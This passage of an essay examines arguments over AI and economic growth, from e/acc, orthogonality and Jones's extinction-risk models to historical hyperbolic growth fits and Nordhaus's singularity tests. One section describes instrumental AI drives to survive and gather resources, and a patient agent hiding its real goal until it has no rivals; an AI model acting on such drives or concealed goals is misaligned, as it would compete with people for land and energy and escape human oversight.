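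Jezos has a better argument. Regulators use simple models of a very complex economy, so he expects many competing experiments to find good uses for a new technology sooner than planners would. This doesn't assume that the universe has a purpose. He cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the economy consists of firms that grow by 1 per cent a year and the other half of firms that grow by 5 per cent. Average growth starts at 3 per cent and rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster firms come to dominate, whereas it would stay at 3 per cent if every firm grew at that rate.

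This is a good reason to distrust a regulator who wants every company to use the same design. But fitness here means only how fast something multiplies, and the theorem also applies to drug-resistant bacteria. Learning by trial and error also requires survivors, so we can't rely on it when a failed experiment could kill everyone.

E/acc doesn't promise the outcome that Andreessen does. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos expects intelligence to leave human bodies behind as it spreads to the stars. He dismisses Bostrom's fear of an advanced economy in which nobody is conscious. He thinks conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious ones, but nobody knows whether consciousness gives any competitive advantage.

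### Whether intelligence needs a further purpose

Land defends a similar preference for intelligence on philosophical grounds. His opponents hold the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at finding the means to it. A chess program, for instance, could search just as deeply for ways to get itself checkmated if its programmer reversed the scoring.

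Bostrom adds that, whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better if it survives, gains resources and becomes more intelligent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had called these tendencies "basic AI drives". In a passage from his 2013 blog post "Against Orthogonality", quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land remarks that even his opponents admit "there are values immanent to advanced intelligence". He then claims that these drives are the only real purposes. In his view, every final goal in nature began as a useful means that became exaggerated, and an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that pursues anything else.

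Land is probably right that final goals began as useful means. Evolution made sugar taste good because sugar supplied energy, and people now want sweetness for its own sake. But useful means have turned into many different final goals, including music, gossip and stamp collecting. Very intelligent people don't all devote their lives to becoming more intelligent, and if Bostrom's thesis is right, we shouldn't expect them to.

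*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defends the claim about competition more carefully. It concedes that reason alone doesn't require a mind to have any particular goal, but argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals are tied to intelligence have a systematic advantage. Goals that distract an agent early on plausibly put it at a disadvantage, but this is much less plausible for a patient agent that wants paperclips. Such an agent could devote itself to gaining intelligence and resources until it had no rivals left, and only then start making paperclips. Before that, it would behave just like Land's winner, so competition couldn't weed it out.

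Land and Bostrom are also partly answering different questions. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents can exist with almost any goal. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, which would pursue whatever goal its designer wrote in. Such agents could be possible even if none ever won a competition.

If the winners do want only more intelligence, Negarestani's objection still applies, because winning doesn't show that they deserved to win. Even if minds are the source of all value, as a defender of Land could argue, it doesn't follow that more intelligence always means more value, because more of something that good things depend on isn't always better. Every human pleasure depends on oxygen, but a planet doesn't keep getting better as its oxygen increases. Land's prediction would also be bad for people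 because, as he and Bostrom agree, an intelligence that wanted only to grow would compete with them for land and energy.

### How much risk growth is worth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, accepts that AI might bring both enormous benefits and extinction, and asks how much of one justifies the other. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g of 10 per cent a year, with a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

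δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, since typical estimates value a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If δ is 1 per cent, the left side is 6 per cent and people should start. If δ is 2 per cent, it is 12 per cent and they should stop at once. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up".

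How long people should continue depends on how fast v rises as they get richer, which depends on a number γ that economists call risk aversion. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing only to 7 on a scale where death is 0 and the average American's life today is 6.

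With a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, how long people should run the AI depends heavily on γ. At γ = 1, they should run it for 40 years, in which time consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction reaches one in three. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. At γ = 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years.

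Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start instead of a risk every year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is a safe world with 2 per cent annual growth and an average lifespan of 100 years.

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives of 200 years | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
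| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or 3, a literal singularity in consumption is worth hardly more risk than 10 per cent growth is. Longer lives matter far more, because a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction, while extra consumption adds less and less to well-being. Both effects are stronger when Jones discounts the future much less heavily: the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, but with doubled lifespans it rises from 30 to 91 per cent.

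This result is the strongest argument in the model for taking a large risk, but it depends on the medicines and the danger coming from the same AI. If narrower AI tools could deliver the medicines without the danger, people would have little reason to take the risk. Jones also leaves out spending on safety, which might make it worth waiting until the risk is lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes such spending and finds that a rational person would devote substantial resources to it and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

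Jones assumes that every survivor consumes the average amount. In the earlier example, where automation multiplied output by 96 and wages fell by two thirds, a worker without capital would have faced the risk of extinction and ended up earning less. By Jones's formula, someone at γ = 2 who consumes half the American average should accept a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction for about five years, while the average American should refuse it. Most people in the world consume less than half the American average, but they have little say over what AI companies build, and everyone faces the same risk.

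### Whether speed shortens the danger

Staying at today's level of technology is also dangerous, because nuclear weapons and laboratories that can engineer viruses already exist. Jones's comparison leaves this out by assuming that a world without AI carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call the danger from existing technology state risk. It accumulates over time, and faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose civilisation becomes safe once its technology is eight times as advanced as now, and faces a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year until then. At 2 per cent growth, that takes 104 years and the total risk is about 10 per cent. At 4 per cent growth, it takes 52 years and the risk is about 5 per cent, but if growth stops for good before that point, the yearly risk continues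 until a catastrophe happens.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that more advanced technology could eventually be safe because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Danger would rise at first and later fall. They call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. Danger falls in this way only if γ is above 1. People with γ = 1, who accept the one-in-three gamble in Jones's model, never become cautious enough, and their chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

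Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their model's parameters partly for illustration. With those parameters, civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. That gain is worth having, but it would disappear if the leap itself carried a risk of just over 1 per cent.

Transition risk comes from developing new technology rather than from living with it. Whether faster development raises the total transition risk depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. Developing technology twice as fast halves the number of years it takes. If the yearly risk doubles, the total stays the same, but if the yearly risk quadruples, the total doubles. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a newer version of the paper, in which the trade-off between the two kinds of risk can make the safest growth rate finite, though still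 above zero.

Suppose the example above also includes a transition risk, which is 0.01 per cent a year at 2 per cent growth and rises with the square of the growth rate. The total risk is then about 11 per cent at 2 per cent growth and 15 per cent at 30 per cent growth. It is lowest, at about 6 per cent, when the economy grows by a little over 6 per cent a year. These numbers are invented, but they show that an argument for faster growth may not extend to explosive growth. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes only that the safest rate is typically positive "and may easily be high".

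The argument also requires safety to keep up with other technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls from positive to zero. AI could easily fit that example, since Ord expects it to speed up capabilities more than safety research. Policy has to respond sensibly too, and *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve, and that people might lock in an AI system's values before they recognise the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper doesn't support Andreessen if he means that society should never give up much consumption for safety.

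Slowing down has a matching weakness, because it helps only if someone uses the time. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, more capable AI and safety research. A pause removes the danger of building stronger models while it lasts, but the existing models remain dangerous. Gan's laboratory therefore does safety research first and then follows its original development path late. Since its computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of that power for work that would have taken half, and it can keep using most of the rest to improve safety. In Gan's scenario, this approach cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the services they would have received over five years. The 75 per cent is a judgement by the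 AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to avoid choosing between speeding technology up and slowing it down. In *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay written partly in response to Andreessen, he proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for defence. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has been good for people so far, but thinks its direction matters as much as its speed. He would speed up air filtration, vaccines, early detection of epidemics, software that is hard to break into, and tools that help people check claims online.

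Buterin argues that people can live safely without a powerful ruler where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, whose mountains helped its cantons stay largely self-governing. Where attack is easy, he argues, frightened people hand power to whoever promises to protect them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise distinguishes redirecting science from slowing it, and suggests that even a few years' head start for protective technology could be quite valuable.

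Competition is less of an obstacle to building defences than to a general slowdown. A country that spends 1 per cent of its output on defences gives up about four months of growth at 3 per cent a year, which is too little for a rival to exploit much. Some defences pay for themselves, such as the security software companies buy to protect their own data. But a landlord who installs equipment that kills airborne viruses pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people his tenants would otherwise have infected. Governments can strengthen the incentive to provide such defences by promising to buy them. In 2020 the United States ordered hundreds of millions of doses of coronavirus vaccine before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and the first ones reached patients within a year.

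But a defence only works if people use it. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries because their owners hadn't installed a security fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Many tools also help attackers as well as defenders. Software that finds security flaws helps whoever acts on the results first, so a government that funded it as a defence might help attackers too. And d/acc offers little protection from harm that involves no attacker, such as losing a job to a machine.

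Buterin conceded in January 2025 that defence might not be ready in time. He suggested making people legally liable for harm their AI systems cause and, if that proved too weak, fitting industrial AI chips with a lock that would stop them running unless three international bodies renewed permission every week. The bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two by refusing. Rival governments would have to agree on the lock beforehand, and the calls made in September 2026 to slow AI have so far produced only voluntary commitments.

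## What the long record of growth shows

The hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted to world population in 1960 reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. As the date comes round, about 8.3 billion people are alive. Some commentators took the forecast, which appeared in the journal *Science*, for a joke about the population fears of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday* (2026), but the statistics behind it were serious. The three had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found a formula that typically missed them by only about 7 per cent:

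N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year, and the 0.87 puts the date in mid-November. Because the power is close to 1, population doubles roughly every time the remaining years halve. This power corresponds to an exponent just above 2 in the growth equation. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years. The three calculated that Napoleon, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

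The next table compares the formula's mid-year values with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The actual population stayed above the doomsday curve for three decades. It fell below the curve in about 1993, but growth had slowed well before that. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0 per cent a year, while the formula implied 1.6. In the 1970s both figures were about 1.9. In the 1980s population grew by 1.8 per cent a year, while the formula implied 2.4, and the total stayed above the curve only because of its earlier lead.

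The curve would have failed soon afterwards anyway, because people can't have children fast enough to keep up with it. From 2002 it required population growth of more than 4 per cent a year. Kenya's rate of natural increase around 1980, one of the fastest ever recorded, was about 3.8 per cent.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues expected growth to speed up because people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at surviving. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so the more flies there are, the slower their numbers grow.

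Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into an economic model. It starts from the fact that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population p:

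growth rate of technology = g × p

where g is the research productivity of one person. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When harvests improve, more children survive, until the extra mouths bring income per person back down to subsistence. Population can then rise only as fast as technology allows. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people, so

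growth rate of population = 3g × p

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, which is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. The result doesn't depend much on the details. Even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, population growth rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, and the curve still reaches infinity.

Kremer compiled population estimates going back a million years. The table below lists some of them, with the growth rate over the period following each date. The last column shows what the growth rate would have been if it had always been proportional to population, using the 1960s ratio of growth rate to population.

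| Year | Population (millions) | Growth a year | Growth if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 0.003% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% | 0.005% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.11% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.18% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.48% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 1.1% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The model does remarkably well at the dates from AD 1000 to 1960 for something so simple, and badly before that. Between 4000 BC and AD 1, world population grew 24-fold, but its growth rate was no higher at the end than at the beginning.

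Kremer's second test doesn't need growth rates. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. Each region then had to rely almost entirely on its own inventors. By the time European ships reconnected them, technology was most advanced in Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The model predicts this order, but the evidence is only suggestive, because there are few regions to compare and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

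The model can't be applied to countries that trade and communicate with each other. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich even though it didn't invent most of the technology it uses.

### The link from output to people

In the loop, people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. The last link broke as birth rates fell. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) quotes United Nations figures showing that women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. This fall is part of the demographic transition, the move from high to low birth and death rates. One common explanation is that better technology made schooling more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Contraception and falling child mortality also lowered birth rates.

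Kremer's fuller model allows for this. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so income slowly rises above subsistence. Once people are rich enough, further income lowers the birth rate instead of raising it, and the loop breaks down.

Von Foerster and his colleagues had expected someone would have to impose the change. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just over two children, perhaps through heavy taxes on larger ones. Governments in China and India did use coercion, but fertility in Brazil fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to fewer than two without a coercive policy.

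What happens to growth once the loop is open depends on how new ideas build on old ones. In a version of the research equation by Charles Jones, which Kremer discusses, technology settles at a growth rate of

n / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of population and φ, which is below 1, measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers find more. If φ is 0.5 and population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent. If population stops growing, technological growth gradually dies away. Rich countries have put this off by sending a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't rise forever.

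Machines that do research could restore the feedback loop. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, blames the fall in population growth for cancelling the singularity, and suggests that AI might revive it by converting money into researchers. If output doubles, its owners can buy twice as many computers and run twice as many artificial researchers on them, whatever happens to the birth rate. Tom Davidson's report on the 30 per cent threshold, Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, finds that standard growth models typically predict an explosion if capital can replace labour well enough. The new loop could also run faster than the old one, because a trained AI system can be running on a second computer within minutes, while a child needs more than twenty years to become a scientist. The ceiling of about 4 per cent a year would then be replaced by one that depends on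 how long it takes to build chip factories and power stations.

This requires machines to do all or nearly all research. If every project still needs a person to run experiments or check results, the number of people still limits the pace. Li and colleagues therefore treat the return of hyperbolic growth as a hypothesis about software and don't claim that anyone has observed it.

The 24 estimates could not show that the third link would fail, because the formula described only the total. It had fitted nearly two thousand years of history, and the total stayed above the curve for almost thirty years after fertility began to fall in the mid-1960s. Only the birth figures could have served as a warning. The same caution applies to people who expect ordinary growth to continue. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, an archived copy of Davidson's report, puts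 growth in income per person in the leading economies at about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. That steady record comes entirely from a period when people did the research.

### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

Von Foerster's failure didn't end attempts to fit such curves. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced population with the world's total output, y, and added chance. Informally, his equation is

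growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the feedback from size to speed, δ covers influences such as wear, and the shocks represent events like epidemics. Shocks have lasting effects. If a plague delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything that depends on the wheel comes later too. Earlier studies, including Kremer's, ignored these effects because they only added a random error to each observation.

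Using output estimates since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, give or take 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. The growth exponent is 1.55. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson derives from the model a 50 per cent chance that growth will reach 30 per cent a year by 2043.

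That tiny probability assumes that the equation is right, so it can't be evidence for the equation. Roodman says the infinity conflicts with the laws of physics, but he takes it as a sign of where the economy may be heading. Output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if the economy ruins something it depends on, such as natural resources. In a related model without randomness, he ran two simulations whose starting levels of technology, capital and skills differed by only 0.3 per cent. The economy exploded around 1800 in one and never escaped poverty in the other.

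He also has a theoretical point that I think deserves more weight than the date.

If every input to the economy, including technology and population, grows out of reinvested output, the economy almost always either grows at an accelerating rate or shrinks. Economists get steady growth in their models by assuming that an input, usually population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the economy. Two centuries of fairly constant growth in the United States are therefore harder to explain than acceleration would be, especially because American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s.

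The evidence for the date is much weaker. The fitted equation contains only total output, so, like the 1960 formula, it doesn't account for the fact that richer people now have fewer children. If output followed a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent and reached infinity in 2047, it would already be growing by about 9 per cent a year in 2026, roughly three times the actual rate.

### Hanson's eras

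In Kremer's table, population grew 24-fold over one long stretch without its growth rate rising, which suggests a different pattern of growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) divides two million years of world output into eras of hunting, farming and industry. Output grows exponentially within each era, at more than a hundred times the rate of the era before.

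| Era | Doubling time | Becomes the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

These figures come from Hanson's draft of May 2000, which reports an average error of 1.7 per cent for his model of eras, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. The comparison somewhat favours the era model, since it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs only two or three. His best hyperbola also reached infinity in 2004.

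The model dates industry late because old and new sectors help each other in it, which makes the changeover very gradual. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he expected growth to keep speeding up. His figures imply growth of nearly 6 per cent a year by 2020. The world economy has been growing at about half that rate, so this part of the model has not held up well.

To forecast the next era, Hanson assumes that it will differ from industry about as much as earlier eras differed from the ones before them. That gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. By the same reasoning, the new era should have begun in 1976 or 1996, after output had doubled as many times as it did under hunting or farming. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an announcement to a mailing list, Hanson had put the next doubling time at between one month and four years, and by December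 2000 he was measuring it in days. The estimates vary so much because they are based on only two or three past transitions. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. That is hard to picture on one planet, but someone who had known only hunting would have found the pace of industry just as hard to picture.

### How good the ancient figures are

Both models depend on knowing how fast people and output grew thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, doubts that anyone knows this well enough. Kremer took his figures for most of the last 12,000 years from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history, and many of the ancient figures are little more than informed guesses. Kremer's table lists 5 million people in 5000 BC and 7 million in 4000 BC. If there were really 6 million people in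 5000 BC, the population grew less than half as fast over that thousand years as the table implies.

Other data sets are a weaker check than their number suggests because they are not fully independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that Angus Maddison's well-known series draws heavily on the same atlas for its figures before 1500. The figures for ancient output are even less independent. Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson used, estimated early incomes from population growth, using a simple relation between the two. A curve fitted to ancient output is therefore largely fitted to the same population estimates.

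Garfinkel thinks the evidence is too poor to show whether growth was speeding up much in the centuries before the industrial revolution. He considers Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to a hyperbola. Another is three S-curves, in which growth slowed in each era until a breakthrough revived it. The alternative he finds most likely is that growth in each era followed no simple law, though there was a rough limit on how fast it could go. He also collected radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought a distinct acceleration in each of several regions, which fits separate breakthroughs better than one smooth curve.

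In the discussion beneath Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mainly tests whether the growth rate was exactly proportional to output, so that B equals 1. Any B above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. He also complained that critics seldom state a model precisely enough to test against data. But he conceded that the industrial revolution was more abrupt than his model predicts. When he fitted the model to the figures up to 1700, it gave a probability of only about 10 per cent for output as high as that of 1820. He now finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over.

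An outcome that a model gave a one-in-ten chance is not enough to reject the model, and two great accelerations are too few to establish a pattern of eras. The views share a broad outline of the past and differ mainly about what follows.

| View of the past | What comes next | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola with shocks (Roodman) | Growth keeps speeding up until something gives way | Median date 2047 |
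| Exponential eras (Hanson) | A jump to an economy that doubles in days or weeks | Within the century |
| Irregular growth within each era (Garfinkel) | No particular forecast | – |
| Growth that depends on population (Jones) | A gradual slowdown | As population stops growing |

The past two centuries fit all four accounts. They could be a pause in a hyperbola, a normal stretch of the industrial era, or the start of a long slowdown. Roodman points out that a series of steps also ends in a singularity, as a hyperbola does, if each era is a hundred times as fast as the last. The era after Hanson's next one could then begin within days. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, judges in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, that the data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

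Growth has become many times faster at least twice, so it is unwise to treat 3 per cent a year as a fixed rate. Better archaeology might show whether those changes were sudden, but it couldn't show whether another is coming. Farming and industrial economies could get more inventors only by raising children, so their records can't show how an economy behaves when it can build inventors.

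## Signs of an explosive or a gradual course in the economy

If machines began to take over the work of inventors, economic statistics should eventually show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021), whose estimate of innovators' profits Andreessen relies on, counts growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity and works out which figures would change on the way there. Most of his data stop around 2015, so his results are dated, but anyone can repeat the tests with newer numbers.

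### Two routes to very fast growth

On the demand side, growth depends on how people divide their spending. The growth rate of the whole economy is roughly the average of the rates in each sector, weighted by spending. Suppose productivity rises by 20 per cent a year in information goods and by 1 per cent everywhere else. If information goods take 5 per cent of spending, the average is just under 2 per cent. If they take half, it is 10.5 per cent. Growth therefore speeds up if people spend a larger share of their money on information goods as those goods get cheaper.

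Nordhaus found that demand mostly doesn't respond that strongly. Spending usually shifts towards sectors that improve slowly, such as health care and education, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Even information technology has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent of US output since the mid-1980s, although the cost of computing fell by about half every year between 1940 and 2014.

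Nordhaus simulates the supply side, where machines replace workers in production. He assumes a fixed number of workers, machines that improve by 10 per cent a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, which makes workers fairly easy to replace. Capital then earns a rising share of income, and its rapid improvement accounts for more and more of total growth. Growth passes 20 per cent at about the time capital's share passes 80 per cent, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By then the model follows Kurzweil's double exponential, which never becomes infinite in finite time. Wages also rise faster and faster, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

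### The supply-side tests, then and now

Nordhaus found that US productivity growth has slowed, whereas an approaching singularity should make it rise decade after decade. Total factor productivity, the output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew fastest in the 1950s and by only about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014.

The newer figures are somewhat better. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but by only 1.9 per cent over the year to that quarter. The average annual rise since 1947 is about 2.1 per cent. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025 and took this as a sign that the benefits of AI were starting to appear. He may be right, but productivity also grew by nearly 3 per cent a year during the internet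 boom, and then growth slowed again.

Nordhaus's result for capital's share of income was positive. The share of income that didn't go to labour had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80 per cent around 2100. In the third quarter of 2025, labour's share of income in American non-farm business fell to 53.8 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving 46.2 per cent for everything else. If that remainder grows at the rate Nordhaus found, it will reach 80 per cent in about 2097, so a decade of progress in AI has hardly moved the date. Economists also disagree about why the share has risen. Less competition between firms could have the same effect as better machines, and so could errors in measuring the income of the self-employed.

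Nordhaus's explosion requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. He put it near 1 but couldn't tell whether it was above or below. More recent estimates are mostly lower. Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate, which Jones and Tonetti cite, is 0.4 to 0.5.

**Capital compared with output.** If machines were multiplying and improving as the simulation requires, quality-adjusted capital should rise ever faster relative to output. Nordhaus found that the ratio of capital to output had instead fallen slowly since 1960. Private investment of all kinds was about 18 per cent of US output in 2025, much the same as before the pandemic, so there is still no general investment boom.

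**Information capital.** Nordhaus's other positive result was that computers, software and similar assets made up a growing share of the capital stock. He thought they were more than a century away from dominating it. This measure has changed the most since he wrote. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77 per cent higher than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. The $725 billion equals a little over 2 per cent of US output, though some of it goes abroad.

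If spending kept growing at 77 per cent a year, it would exceed the entire output of the United States in about seven years, so either output must also grow faster or spending must slow down. The stock of information capital also grows more slowly than the purchases suggest, because an AI chip may be obsolete within about five years.

The AI investment boom has also made ordinary growth figures harder to interpret. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of US output but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of 2025. Much of that equipment was imported, which reduces the net contribution, and interest rates might have been lower without the boom, encouraging other investment. Growth from building data centres shows only that companies expect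 AI to be useful.

Official statistics may miss some of the benefits of computing, but probably not enough to hide an economic explosion. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving much faster than the official figures showed, the industries that use them should have unexplained jumps in productivity, but he found none through 2014. Free chatbots are a newer possible source of missing output. Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion more to American consumers in 2024 than they paid for it, which is about a third of one per cent of output.

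Two of Nordhaus's six original results were weakly positive, and both put the singularity at least a century away. Hanson stresses in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that the other four point in the wrong direction. I think that verdict is fair for the model but is weaker evidence about the future. Growth stays modest for decades even in Nordhaus's own simulation, and his dates assume that past trends will continue. A machine that could do nearly any job would change the elasticity, and no trend in the accounts would give much warning of its arrival.

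### Why automation need not cause an explosion

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that an economy can automate a great deal and still grow slowly if the remaining work is hard to do without. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. As automated tasks become cheap, the share of spending on each one falls, while the tasks people still do become relatively expensive. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the growing number of automated tasks can offset this fall, keeping growth and capital's share of income steady. This is consistent with the past two centuries of automation. The model still allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research.

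The simplest case has two equally important tasks, A and B, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5:

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Let A be software and B be construction, both starting at 1, so that output is also 1. If A rises to 10, output rises to 1.82, and if A rises to 100, output rises to 1.98. If A is unlimited, the first term disappears and output is 2. Unlimited productivity in half the economy only doubles output because construction is a weak link, a task that is hard to improve and hard to replace. Software's share of spending falls from a half to 9 per cent when A is 10, and to 1 per cent when A is 100.

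The limit depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The limit disappears once the elasticity reaches 1. At 0.9 it still exists, but the economy could grow 512-fold before reaching it, so it would have little effect for a long time. Even at low elasticities, the limit disappears if machines learn to do B as well, because B then no longer holds back growth.

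This calculation also assumes that workers stay in their current jobs. If software no longer needed anyone, the half of the workforce that had been writing it could become builders. If they were as good at it as the existing builders, construction would double and output would reach 4 instead of 2. That is still finite, but an output of 2 is a low estimate of what automation could do once people have had time to change jobs.

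Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the argument for the United States. Software is about 2 per cent of output, so at an elasticity of 0.5 unlimited software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. If productivity became unlimited in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 18 per cent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

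They also find that automation accounts for most past growth. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the later growth in American total factor productivity would not have happened, because the gain comes from moving work to machines that keep improving. They get their history of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic. If the true pace of automation was half as fast, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

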